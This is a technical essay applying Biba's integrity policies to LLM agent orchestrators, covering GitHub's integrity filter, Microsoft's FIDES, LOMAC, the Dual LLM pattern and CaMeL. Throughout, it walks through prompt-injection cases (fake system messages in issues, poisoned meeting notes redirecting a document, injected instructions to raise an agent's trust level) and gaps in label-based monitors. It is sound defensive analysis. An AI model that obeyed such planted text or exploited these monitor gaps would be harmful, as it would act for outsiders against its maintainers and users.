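No method gets the fourth row right. A maintainer receives a crash report by email, pastes it into the chat and adds "please deal with this". The text arrives through the maintainer's account and the trusted channel, and the orchestrator is the first agent to read it. Narisetty and colleagues credit Willison with identifying this failure, in which the labels are wrong at the source. A better interface could mark the pasted passage as Low and separate it from the maintainer's own sentence. Strict integrity would then forbid the orchestrator to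 read part of its own instructions, so the interface would have to send that part to a Low subagent. Users may not tolerate this for long, because they paste text into a chat to have it read.

A false High label can affect much more than the mislabeled object. If the pasted email counts as High, T3.2 still holds for the labels but no longer restricts anything the email influences. The orchestrator may read the email and deploy, and it may send instructions based on the email to every High subagent. Suppose that one in a hundred objects marked High contains an outsider's text, and that the errors are independent. An orchestrator that reads 200 objects marked High then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of reading at least one that is mislabeled.

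A false Low label stops a job that should have gone ahead, and somebody complains, whereas a false High label causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. Maintainers who correct labels only in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise them. Defaults matter for the same reason. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a forgotten label defaults to trusted in FIDES, a system that attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to an agent's data. If the default were Low, a forgotten label would instead stop a job and prompt a complaint.

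### Faults at the High level

Even if every label is correct and the orchestrator has read only High data, it can still merge the wrong branch. The orchestrator is a High subject changing a High object, so A3.7 requires only High ≤ High, and the monitor allows the merge.

Biba called this an internal threat, meaning that the subsystem is itself malicious or, more likely, incorrect. He explained his categories with threats to a person's body. A knife attack is external and direct, poison hidden in food is external and indirect, and self-harm is internal. Strict integrity controls what reaches a subject from outside, much as keeping suspected poisoners out of the kitchen guards against poisoning but not self-harm. A faulty subject may make the same kinds of access as a sound one, so a monitor that compares levels would allow them.

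Biba therefore assumed that someone had already established that the program behaved properly. He also expected a mandatory policy to have little effect on accidents. He wrote that a sufficiently privileged program will sometimes make a bad change by mistake, and compared this to a long-lived monkey eventually typing *Hamlet*.

The Purdue University lecture sets out what trusting a subject at a given level could mean. The most demanding version is that the subject produces good output from any data. Strict integrity needs only a weaker version, that the subject produces good output when its inputs are good. That assumption is much harder to meet for a language model than for the small, carefully specified programs Biba had in mind. An orchestrator that invents a version number after reading only merged code, for example, fails to meet it.

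A program with permission to change High objects can corrupt them on its own, so somebody has to justify giving it that permission. For the release orchestrator, that justification has to come from tests, limits on what it can merge, and human review. The High label records the maintainers' decision to trust the orchestrator but isn't evidence that the decision was right.

### GitHub's read floor

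GitHub runs something close to A3.6 in production. Its Agentic Workflows let coding agents handle jobs such as sorting issues and writing tests. They became generally available on free and paid plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Their integrity filter gives each piece of GitHub content one of five levels, which GitHub defines as follows.

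| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests (proposed code changes) and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from an outside copy of the repository; everything in private repositories; trusted bots and named trusted users |
| unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
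| none | Everything else, including content from people with no history in the project |
| blocked | Anything from users on a block list |

A workflow's author picks one of the first four as its floor, in a setting called min-integrity. When the agent asks for a list of issues, a gateway outside the model filters it, and the agent gets the shorter list with no notice that anything is missing. A log for the maintainers records each removed issue, its author and the reason for removal. Withholding notice of removals from the agent fits the strict reading of what counts as a signal. It also means that an agent asked how many bug reports are open may unknowingly give a wrong number.

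Two components share the work. A guard, written specifically for GitHub content, inspects each response and attaches a set of tags to every item. The reference monitor then compares sets, with no information about what the tags stand for. According to GitHub Next, a read may go ahead if the item's integrity tags include all those in the agent's minimum:

minimum tags of the agent ⊆ tags of the item.

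For writes, the target's integrity tags must all be among the agent's, which reverses the rule for reads. The read and write rules are A3.6 and A3.7 with "is a subset of" in place of "≤". If each level carries the tags of the levels below it, an agent with a floor of "approved" can read only data that has the tags {none, unapproved, approved}. The gateway passes a collaborator's comment, which has all three, and removes a first-time contributor's comment, which lacks "approved".

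The division keeps the monitor small enough to check thoroughly, and a new data source needs only a new guard. However, the guards must handle all the difficulty of assigning labels. GitHub's guard assigns them mainly by author, so it has the weaknesses expected from the earlier table. Its built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent, and Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies and often quotes release notes written by outsiders. A comment that Copilot writes after reading a stranger's issue can therefore rank as approved, even though the stranger may have influenced it.

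In private repositories, the guard assigns labels by source. It treats everything there as approved, including a customer's email that an employee has pasted into an issue, and GitHub sets no minimum integrity level for these repositories by default. Maintainers can also raise an individual item's label by hand, which is a form of endorsement.

The filter applies to what the agent reads from GitHub and has no separate level for a subagent's reply. Maintainers who want a High agent and a Low one can run two workflows with different floors, but these might influence each other through saved files. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) addresses this by keeping the agents' shared memory in four branches, one for each possible floor. A workflow with the floor "approved" receives files from its own branch and from "merged", but never from "unapproved" or "none". A workflow with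 the floor "none" receives files from all four. GitHub calls this "read-down" access, but in Biba's terms the lower agent is reading up, which A3.6 allows.

If a workflow has no floor, its files go into the lowest branch, so forgetting to set one makes the workflow less convenient for its author, not less safe. The rule for older files is less cautious. The specification acknowledges that memory from before the change has no record of where it came from, yet any such files that turn up go into the merged branch, where agents at every level can read them. A stranger's text that an agent saved under the old system could therefore get the highest label.

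GitHub Next states two limits of its system. Comments from an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account still count as approved. The system also tracks secrecy labels but does not yet enforce them, so the filter does not stop an agent from copying private material into a public place. A smaller gap affects setup steps that run before the agent starts. A proxy applies the floor, but not the block list, to their GitHub requests, so text from a blocked collaborator can reach those steps.

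What the agent can write depends on configuration. By default the agent has read-only permissions, and a separate job with its own permissions makes the changes the agent requests. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant write permissions directly or add custom jobs. If an author sets a low floor so that an agent can read strangers' issues, and then gives the same agent permission to push code, the author has removed the barrier that A3.7 was meant to provide.

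## The low-water mark: the orchestrator may read, and then loses authority

Under Biba's low-water mark policy, any subject may read any object, but a subject that reads something below its own level drops to that level and stays there. An orchestrator that opens a Low reply can still read, reason and start Low subagents, but it can no longer merge or deploy.

Biba adapted the low-water mark from secrecy systems, which tracked a high-water mark, the most secret level a program had read so far. The low-water mark records the lowest integrity level a program has read.

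### The update rule and its theorem

The policy has three axioms in the MITRE report. Here il(s) is the subject's level before an access, and il′(s) is its level immediately afterwards.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A3.1 | s observes o ⇒ il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)) | After a read, a subject's level is the lower of its old level and the level of what it read |
| A3.2 | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may change only objects at or below its current level |
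| A3.3 | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may start or signal only subjects at or below its current level |

A3.2 and A3.3 repeat the write and invocation rules of strict integrity. Only the read rule is new, but it changes the effect of the other two because il(s) can now fall during a run. A High orchestrator that reads merged code stays at min(High, High) = High. Reading one public comment lowers it to min(High, Low) = Low. Reading merged code after that leaves it at min(Low, High) = Low, so no later read can raise it.

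The system no longer has to fix a subagent's level before it starts. A subagent can start High and stay High while it reads only merged code. If it turns out to need a public page, it can open the page, but the subagent's reply will then be Low.

No information transfer path leads upward under the low-water mark policy (Biba's theorem T3.1), just as none does under strict integrity (T3.2). The two proofs differ only in the part about reading. When subject sᵢ reads oᵢ, A3.1 brings the subject's level down to at most il(oᵢ). A subject's level never rises, so it is still at most il(oᵢ) when sᵢ changes oᵢ₊₁.

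Biba assumed that each subject on the path reads before it writes, and that accesses to an object happen one at a time. The order matters because a Low reply read after a deployment came too late to affect it, so the orchestrator has broken no rule. The timing is harder to get right when agents run several tool calls at once. The monitor has to lower the orchestrator's label before the reply's text enters the context. Otherwise, the model can request a deployment after the text enters but before the label drops.

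The two theorems have the same conclusion, so both policies protect High objects equally well from a stranger's text. Some recent work combines them. Narisetty and colleagues, for example, describe Biba's read rule as a ban on reading lower data unless the reader drops to that data's level. Biba kept the two policies separate, and they have opposite effects on an orchestrator. Under no read down, the monitor withholds the Low reply and the orchestrator can still deploy, while under the low-water mark the orchestrator gets the reply but can no longer deploy. Developers who see "no read down" in a product's documentation should check which policy the product enforces.

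### Three jobs in two orders

Suppose the release orchestrator starts at High integrity and has a code job, a summary job and the rollback job. It reads each subagent's reply itself.

| Order | First job | Second job | Third job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summary, rollback | Merges the code and stays High | Reads the summary, drops to Low and posts it | Reads the crash findings, but the monitor blocks the rollback |
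| Summary, code, rollback | Reads the summary, drops to Low and posts it | Reads the code findings, but the monitor blocks the merge | Reads the crash findings, but the monitor blocks the rollback |

The orchestrator finishes two jobs if it starts with the code job but only one if it starts with the summary, even though the tools and texts are the same and there has been no attack.

When the summary comes first, the code job has a problem even before the merge, because A3.3 bars a Low orchestrator from starting a High subagent. It can start a Low one, which may read the merged code but can only send back a Low reply. Even a High reply wouldn't help, because the orchestrator would still be Low after reading it.

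The rollback fails in both orders because the orchestrator has to read the crash findings before it can decide. The version jobs fail for the same reason. Scheduling therefore helps only jobs whose privileged action needs no Low data. The orchestrator would finish seven of the ten jobs if it did all four code jobs first, but only three if it started with any Low job. A random order would average much closer to three.

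In principle, the low-water mark never does worse than strict integrity, because it permits every run that strict integrity permits. The levels in those runs are also the same, since a subject that reads nothing below its own level never drops. The subagents could post their own summaries, and the orchestrator could leave them unread and stay High. The losses come from letting the orchestrator choose what to read, and a language model may not foresee that reading one comment now will prevent it from deploying in an hour.

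Outsiders can exploit this without a successful prompt injection. If the orchestrator reads one harmless sentence from them, every release is blocked for the rest of the run. Strict integrity doesn't have this weakness, because the monitor refuses the read and the orchestrator carries on.

Biba complained of the policy's "rather disagreeable behavior". A subject can inadvertently sabotage its own work by reading something that leaves it unable to change the objects it needs to change, and he saw no way to recover except reinitialising the subject. General-purpose programs are also awkward to write when any read can shrink the set of things they may change. An orchestrator may plan to read the comments, fix the bug and deploy the fix, and discover only at the last step that the plan was impossible from the start. Microsoft suggests making orchestrators aware of labels and policies so that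 they can plan around such blocks. That would reduce wasted work without requiring trust in the model, because the monitor still decides what to allow.

### Letting objects fall, or only keeping a record

Biba also considered two variants that never refuse a write. In one, objects fall as well as subjects. A read lowers the subject as before, and a write lowers the object:

il′(o) = min(il(s), il(o)).

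Suppose the orchestrator keeps a High memory file of notes for later sessions. During one session it reads a public comment, drops to Low and adds a note to the file. The write succeeds, and the file becomes Low. Every later orchestrator starts High, reads the file and drops to Low at once. Biba expected the same outcome more generally, with careless subjects lowering every subject and object to the lowest level that any subject had accessed.

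Labelling each note separately would limit the damage, since a new Low note would not affect the older High notes. But a Low orchestrator could still overwrite a High note, and although the label would reveal the change, the original would be lost. Biba also objected that this variant makes improper changes apparent but does not prevent them. Detecting a change afterwards may be enough for a memory file with backups, but it isn't enough for a deployment, because users may have installed the release before anybody looks at its label.

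The audit variant gives each subject and object a separate "corruption level", cl, and updates it by the same minimum rule on every read and write. An object's cl is then the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced it. The variant doesn't change the access levels or enforce anything, so if the release orchestrator reads a public page and later deploys, the deployment goes through with a cl of Low. If the maintainers later discover an attack, they can list every release with a Low cl and inspect those first.

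Biba noted that a trace of the accesses actually used to change an object could refine its cl. An agent's log can provide part of that trace. It can show that the page arrived after the model had requested the deployment, but not that the model ignored a page it had already read.

The log also needs an integrity label. If it quotes the public page, an orchestrator that reads the log to investigate a failure also reads text written by a stranger. The log could keep the monitor's own entries, such as times and action names, separate from quoted text. The orchestrator could then read those entries without dropping to a lower integrity level, provided no Low agent chose their contents.

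Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, offers something close to the audit variant. In dry-run mode, the framework carries labels along but blocks nothing, and the developer uses the audit log to see what enforcement would have stopped. Microsoft recommends this as a first step when adding labels to an existing agent. It is a sensible way to find missing or excessive labels, but the agent gains no protection until the developer turns enforcement on.

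### LOMAC on ordinary Linux machines

The low-water mark has had a practical test outside AI. Fraser (2001), in *LOMAC*, described a module that administrators could load into a standard Linux system to enforce a version of the policy. The module uses two levels: High, for the core system processes, programs, libraries and configuration files, and Low, for users' own files, downloads and everything that arrives over the network. A file's level never changes, but a High process that reads a Low file drops to Low permanently.

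New processes inherit the level of the process that started them, so LOMAC can sort processes without a list of risky programs or users. An ordinary user's command shell reads its settings from the user's Low home directory as soon as it starts, so it drops to Low, and everything the user launches from it starts Low. The administrator's home directory is High, so the administrator's shell stays High until it reads something Low. After that it cannot change system files, even though it still runs as root. Similarly, a Low orchestrator may hold valid deployment credentials and still be unable to deploy.

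LOMAC cannot distinguish a program compromised by Low data from one that has read Low data and still works properly, so it demotes both. Maintaining the labels adds little overhead. Building a Linux kernel took 278.05 seconds with LOMAC and 269.61 without it, averaged over ten runs, a slowdown of 3.1%. Program launches slowed more, with throughput down 16.4% in a separate benchmark, but Fraser had not yet optimised the code. An agent usually spends far longer waiting for its model than a monitor needs to compare two labels, so for agents, blocked work matters more than the time spent checking labels.

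Fraser had no formal study of how much LOMAC interfered with people's work, only an anecdote. He reinstalled it on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to mention it. The scientist didn't notice for 11 days, but had used the machine only lightly in that time.

Early versions were much easier to notice. In *LWM*, a message to the developers of another operating system, Fraser (2000) described what happened when he ran a program to list the active processes and piped its output into a second program for display. The listing program read some Low system information and dropped to Low. It could then no longer write to the High pipe between the two programs, so the display stayed empty. A subagent that starts High and opens a public page halfway through its job could fail in the same way, because it could no longer write to the High channel on which the orchestrator expects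 its answer.

Fraser's remedy at the time was to treat all the programs in such a pipeline as one subject, so that when one dropped to a lower level, they all did. In an agent hierarchy, the orchestrator would then lose its authority as soon as any subagent opened a public page, even if the orchestrator never read the reply. A later prerelease of LOMAC experimented with giving pipes their own levels. That suits agents better, because a reply with its own level lowers the orchestrator only if the orchestrator reads it.

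Another fault in LOMAC has a close parallel in agent systems. Early versions checked a file's name and then let the kernel fetch the name again, so a program could swap in a different name between the check and the use. A monitor that approves the deployment of a branch has the same flaw if someone can add code to the branch before the deployment runs. It should approve one exact version and deploy only that version.

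LOMAC also failed to control files that a program had mapped into its memory, because the program could change them without making a system call that LOMAC checked. Fraser proposed revoking or restricting dangerous mappings whenever a process's level dropped. Similarly, an orchestrator may have opened a session on the deployment server while its own label was High. Lowering that label won't protect the server if the session stays open and nobody checks the commands sent through it.

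LOMAC treated everything in the shared temporary directory as Low, so editors and compilers that relied on that directory could not work properly at High. Fraser considered keeping a separate directory for each level, as GitHub does with its agents' memory branches, or giving each file its creator's level. A scratch folder that several agents share needs one of these two fixes.

### The programs that LOMAC had to trust

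Some essential programs could not work under LOMAC's rules at all. Fraser kept a short list of trusted programs that never drop:

- The DHCP client, pump, asks a server on the network for settings and writes them into the machine's configuration files. LOMAC is designed to stop remote parties from changing those files through local programs, and that is the client's whole purpose.
- The system logger, syslogd, collects messages from Low programs and writes them to the High system log.
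- The SSH server, sshd, lets administrators log in remotely. Without an exemption it would drop on receiving its first data from the network, and every shell it started would be Low.

The exemption only prevents a program's level from dropping, so it has no effect on a trusted program that starts Low. But if an attacker takes over a trusted program that is running High, LOMAC does not protect the High part of the system from it.

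An agent system would need the same exemptions. The version jobs resemble the DHCP client, since they take a value from outside and write it into something High. The service that brings the maintainers' instructions to the orchestrator from a chat window or a phone resembles the SSH server. Those instructions arrive over a network, so if the rule were applied strictly, the service would drop to Low before it delivered any of them. It has to check who sent a message and pass it on as High, even though a maintainer may have pasted in somebody else's text.

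The logger is the most awkward case. Untrusted text in a Linux system log is mostly harmless because few programs take instructions from the log. But an orchestrator that reads the log to find out why a job failed might well follow instructions it finds there. Developers can exempt the component that writes the log, but the text it copies from Low agents should keep its Low label.

These exemptions are tolerable for small programs with narrow jobs, which somebody can examine. A component that accepts a version number and rejects anything else could qualify. Exempting the orchestrator would let a language model read anything and keep its full authority, which is Biba's ring policy without the checking that policy requires. In his message to the developers, Fraser listed reliance on trusted programs as a weakness of the low-water mark and added that strict integrity shares it. He had chosen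 the low-water mark because he put compatibility ahead of quality of protection.

### One label for the whole context

For a language model, the context is the natural thing to label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes how Agent Framework does this, using an experimental implementation of FIDES. The context's label is the most restrictive combination of the labels on everything the model has read so far in the run. This is A3.1 with the context as the subject. Developers mark tools that must not run in an untrusted context, and the framework checks the label before each call.

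Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports and can also read and write files in the repository. It opens a public issue that contains a genuine build error followed by a fake system message. The framework labels the whole issue untrusted because the error and the message arrived in one tool result. The agent can then still summarise the issue and read files, but the framework blocks any call to the tool that writes them. A developer can configure it to require human approval instead. In this example the model reads the issue directly, but by default the framework hides untrusted results behind variables, and the agent's context becomes untrusted only if the agent requests their contents.

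Labelling mistakes do more damage when one label covers the whole context. Under strict integrity, a label that is too low blocks the job that needs that item. Under the low-water mark, it blocks every privileged action for the rest of the run. According to Microsoft's post, a tool without a label counts as trusted, the fault that Narisetty and colleagues criticised. According to Microsoft's documentation for the framework, however, the output of unlabelled tools is untrusted by default. That is safer, but a single forgotten label can then demote an agent that has read nothing suspicious.

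GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for the same rule. According to Microsoft, it updates a context label after every tool result and attaches that label to later tool calls. The labels come from GitHub's server, which marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. The release orchestrator's project is public, so with these labels, reading the merged code would turn its context Low, and the four code jobs would fail along with the version and rollback jobs. GitHub's integrity filter, which ranks merged code highest, would keep the orchestrator High.

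The gateway behind GitHub's filter can enforce either policy, or so its code documentation on pkg.go.dev indicates. In "strict" mode it blocks a read that breaks the rules, and in "filter" mode it removes the offending items from a list. In "propagate" mode it allows the read and lowers the agent, while still blocking forbidden writes. Because the gateway represents an integrity level as a set of tags, it replaces the minimum in A3.1 with an intersection:

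new tags of the agent = old tags of the agent ∩ tags of the item.

An agent with the tags {none, unapproved, approved} that reads a stranger's comment tagged {none} keeps only the intersection, {none}. When the levels form a simple ladder, the intersection matches the minimum. Sets can also differ without either one ranking above the other. If an agent holds one approval tag for a web application and another for a payment service, and reads a maintainer's comment that carries only the web application's tag, the intersection removes the payment tag. The agent then loses its authority over the payment service, although everything it read was trustworthy. Biba's definition allows for this, since his "min" returns the highest level below both inputs. An orchestrator that works across several projects could therefore gradually lose its authority without reading anything from an outsider.

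### Getting the level back

Microsoft says in both of its accounts of Agent Framework that once an untrusted issue has entered the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. Deleting the issue's text isn't enough. tianpan.co's *Conversation History Is a Trust Boundary, Not a Text Blob* (2026) points out that a model may have quoted or paraphrased a poisoned input in one of its earlier turns, where it now looks like the model's own reasoning. Suppose the orchestrator reads a false claim on a public page that the maintainers have moved releases to a new branch, and writes in its plan, "Next: deploy from the new branch." If a developer then deletes the page from the context, the false claim remains in the plan with no record of its source.

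Deletion works if it removes everything from the Low read onwards, including what the model wrote afterwards. The context is then the same as it was before the read, so the minimum integrity level of its contents is High again. An ordinary program that has read Low data may have altered its memory in ways that nobody can easily trace, but a language model's working state is largely text that the system can cut at an exact point. The orchestrator loses any information it gained after that point. Files it wrote in the meantime keep their Low labels, and reading one would lower it again.

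Summarising the context does not restore the level. Long-running agents often replace an old conversation with a summary to save room, but the model that writes the summary has to read the Low text first. By A3.1 that model is Low when it writes, so the summary is Low too. The same is true if a separate model writes the summary. The summary may even make matters worse by leaving out one of the maintainers' restrictions while keeping the stranger's claim. Microsoft mentions a possible "label decay" to account for summarising, but has not built it. If a label rose automatically after a certain number of summaries, an attacker would only need to plant a claim that survived that many summaries.

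Biba's own remedy is a fresh orchestrator, which works if it starts from High data alone. The old orchestrator, now Low, cannot start the new one, because A3.3 forbids a Low subject to invoke a High one, and in LOMAC a Low process has only Low children. A subject that is still High has to start it, such as a maintainer or a scheduler that reads no replies.

The new orchestrator must also learn what remains to be done without reading its predecessor's notes, which are Low. It can take the list of jobs from the maintainers and the list of completed merges from the monitor's records. Agent Framework can store sessions, which Microsoft describes as conversation context. Restoring a session saved after a Low read brings the Low text back, so it doesn't count as a fresh start. Long-term memory has the same problem because, as tianpan.co notes, its trustworthiness depends on every earlier session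 that wrote to it.

A later version of LOMAC makes recovery more convenient. The DragonFly BSD manual page *mac lomac.4* describes auxiliary labels that let a program start at a lower level and keep the ability to raise it again. This would be dangerous in an orchestrator if the model could decide when to raise its level. The proof of T3.1 relies on the level never rising between a read and a write, and an injected instruction could tell the model to raise its level before deploying. Code outside the model would have to raise the level instead, after cutting the context back.

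The maintainers could avoid most of these repairs by starting a fresh orchestrator for every job. Each would begin High, so the four code jobs and the three summary jobs would finish in any order, but this would mean reloading the instructions and the relevant code ten times. The version and rollback jobs would still fail, because each requires the same orchestrator to read the Low reply and then take the privileged action.

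## Labels on single values: passing output on without reading it

Under the low-water mark, one label covers the whole context, so reading a single public comment can make an orchestrator lose its authority. A finer scheme labels each value separately and keeps Low values out of the context. The orchestrator's model receives only an opaque reference, a name such as page_0 that stands for the value. The model can ask a tool to post page_0 or a subagent to summarise it, and the orchestrator stays High because its model has read nothing Low.

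### Denning's lattice

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described the permitted flows of information in a system as a lattice. This is a set of labels with an order, which determines where data may flow, and an operation that combines any two labels into one. For integrity, High data may flow to Low places but Low data may not flow to High ones, and combining two labels gives the lower of them. A value that a program computes from several inputs therefore has the level

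il(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = min(il(x₁), …, il(xₙ)).

If a program joins the High text "Update the library to version" to a Low "2.4.1", the whole sentence is Low. The order in which the program combines its inputs doesn't affect the label, so the system can label a long computation one step at a time.

This applies the minimum from A3.1 to values instead of subjects. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, whose lattice reverses Biba's order by putting trusted data at the bottom and untrusted data at the top. Labels therefore move up the lattice in cases where Biba's would move down.

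They also describe a richer label, the set of people who could have written a value. Combining two such labels gives their union. If Ana and Ben can edit one file, and Ben and a stranger can edit another, then all three could have influenced anything computed from both. A policy can use these sets to make distinctions that High and Low cannot. For example, it could let a library's own developers influence which version of that library a project uses, but nothing else.

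### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described an early design that uses opaque references. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and has tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has none. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries values between the two models. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

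1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

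Neither the email nor the summary enters the privileged model's context. The controller handles Low text without its own integrity level dropping, like the trusted programs in LOMAC. It is easier to trust than a language model because it copies the text without interpreting it. The names must not depend on the content, for the same reason that listing filenames counts as a read. FIDES builds its names from the tool, a running number and the field. The notice that the summary is ready is still a signal from the Low side, so the pattern is slightly looser than strict integrity.

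Willison made an exception for output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. He still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another flaw in the pattern, according to Willison (2025) in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract both items, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's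 address instead of Bob's. Every step still runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

Not reading the output protects the orchestrator's choice of actions, but not the values those actions use. In Biba's terms, the notes, the quarantined model, the variable and the controller form a path from Low data to a privileged action, which T3.2 rules out. Closing that path requires checking a value's label when a tool uses it.

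### CaMeL: a program written from the request alone

CaMeL, which the DeepMind researchers built, adds that check. Its privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, calling the tools and using the quarantined model as a function that extracts information (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

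Willison gives the example of sending a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the user's last email. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address and sends the reminder to it. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted because it comes from the email. A policy might always let the program fetch email but let it send only to trusted recipients, and require it to ask the user about any other address.

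Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading. A strict policy can also block what the user asked for. Requiring an identity number labeled High would have stopped the smart-home attack by Ji and colleagues, but it would also have stopped the honest version of the request, because the owner had told the agent to take the number from a message.

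The interpreter must also apply the minimum rule correctly in every operation. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into fixed text. With that fault, a Low version number would become High as soon as a program wrote it into a line of a configuration file. A single label for the whole context is less precise, but it gives programmers fewer chances to make such mistakes.

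Labels can also be lost when the program fails and the privileged model has to write another. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with clean labels even though the last error message may depend on Low data. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the influence, but Garby and colleagues object that this offers no formal guarantee. Their own agent, Randori, first tests its program in a simulated environment, where the errors it learns from contain no outside data. It moves on to real data only when the program works.

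Writing the program in advance lets a checker examine it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them. They label each value with one of four ranks: trusted, user, untrusted and, lowest of all, output from the quarantined model. It is reasonable to rank that output below the text it came from, because the quarantined model can add its own mistakes.

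In one short example, a program reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them and sends a direct message to that address. This program breaks a rule that direct messages may go only to trusted recipients. Before the program runs, the checker can show the privileged model the path that breaks the rule, and the model can revise its plan. Outside data can't influence the revision because no tool has fetched anything yet. However, the checker treats every loop as if it may run any number of times, so it can reject a safe program. Conditions that depend on actual values can be checked only when the program runs.

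### FIDES: hidden until the model asks to look

FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a model requests one tool call, gets the result and decides what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model never sees the results of its tool calls, but in FIDES the model sees any result that would not lower its context. It can also ask to see the rest, at a price:

1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the context. It shows the model any part at the context's level or above, and hides lower parts in variables.
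2. The model can use a variable's name as an argument in a later tool call. FIDES substitutes the value, with its label, just before the call.
3. The model can ask a quarantined model a question about some variables. The answer goes into a new variable, whose level is the minimum of the context's level and the levels of all the variables in the question.
4. The model can inspect a variable. The content then enters the context, and the context drops to the content's level.

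The last operation is the low-water mark, except that the model chooses for each value whether to accept the lower integrity. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reproduces the prompt that guides this choice. The prompt instructs the model to query the quarantined model separately for each argument, and to expand a variable when it must know the content to decide its next action. The model sometimes chooses badly. In one test, it lowered its integrity by listing all the channels in a chat workspace, although the user had already named the channel. Such a mistake loses work but doesn't weaken the protection, because the policy engine checks the labels whatever the model decides.

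When a model is shown only part of a result, the parts need to be labelled carefully. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the test set targeted it. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see each transaction's amount and date but not its description. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, and its context was still labelled High. But whoever sends a payment also chooses the amount, so they can influence the agent's decision through a field too small to hold an injected instruction.

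The number of hidden items can do the same. If FIDES treats a list as High and hides each crash report in it separately, the orchestrator cannot read the reports but can count them. A dozen strangers would change that count by filing false reports.

The policy engine needs two kinds of label for each tool call. One belongs to the call itself and equals the level of the context in which the model requested it. The others belong to the arguments, which may come from variables and have lower levels. Under the strictest integrity policy that Costa and colleagues define, a consequential call may go ahead only if

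min(il(call), il(a₁), …, il(aₙ)) = High,

where a₁, …, aₙ are the arguments. A more permissive policy requires only the call and some of the arguments to be High. When the agent sends a message, for instance, the recipient must be High but the text may be Low. The most permissive version checks only the call, and Costa and colleagues use it in most of their worked examples. It guarantees that no outsider chose the action, but an outsider may have chosen any value that the action uses.

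### The version-number job, step by step

The outcome of the version jobs depends on which of these policies applies. Suppose the release orchestrator runs on FIDES, with the quarantined model as its subagent. The maintainers have asked the orchestrator to update a library to the version given on a public page.

| Step | What happens | Context | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator's model reads the maintainers' instruction | High | Instruction: High |
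| 2 | A tool fetches the page, and FIDES hides it in page_0 | High | page_0: Low |
| 3 | The quarantined model extracts the version number, and FIDES hides it in version_0 | High | version_0: min(High, Low) = Low |
| 4 | The orchestrator's model requests the update, giving the library's name and version_0 | High | Call: High; name: High; version: Low |
| 5 | FIDES substitutes the number, and the policy engine applies the strictest policy | High | min(High, High, Low) = Low, so the engine refuses the call |

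The refusal comes at step 5, before the update tool runs, and the orchestrator loses only this job. Its context is still High, so it can merge code or deploy immediately afterwards. It can also pass a hidden summary to a tool that posts in a public thread, if the policy accepts Low text there. The four code jobs and the three summary jobs can therefore finish in any order in a single run.

If the model inspects version_0 before step 4, the context drops to Low. Everything the model writes after that is Low, including the call and the library's name. The policy engine still blocks the update, but it also blocks every privileged action for the rest of the run.

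The policy that checks only the call allows the update in step 5. A stranger who controls the page could then put an old release with a known security hole into the project. He could not pick a different library or cause an unrelated deployment, as he might have if the orchestrator had read the page.

The choice between the policies depends on what each argument can do. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes classifying every tool field in advance and rejecting calls with unclassified fields. Fields that select, authorise or shape an effect, such as the target of a change or the record of its approval, require authority. Other fields only carry quoted text. The word "approved" from a stranger's message may therefore appear in a comment but not in the approval field.

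Some content looks like plain data but changes what software does. Santos-Grueiro includes patches, configuration files and package manifests (which list the other software a project depends on) in this group. A version number in a manifest determines which code the project installs, so the version jobs need the stricter check, though they wouldn't if the number only went into a public summary. But if another agent later reads that summary, the number is untrusted input again.

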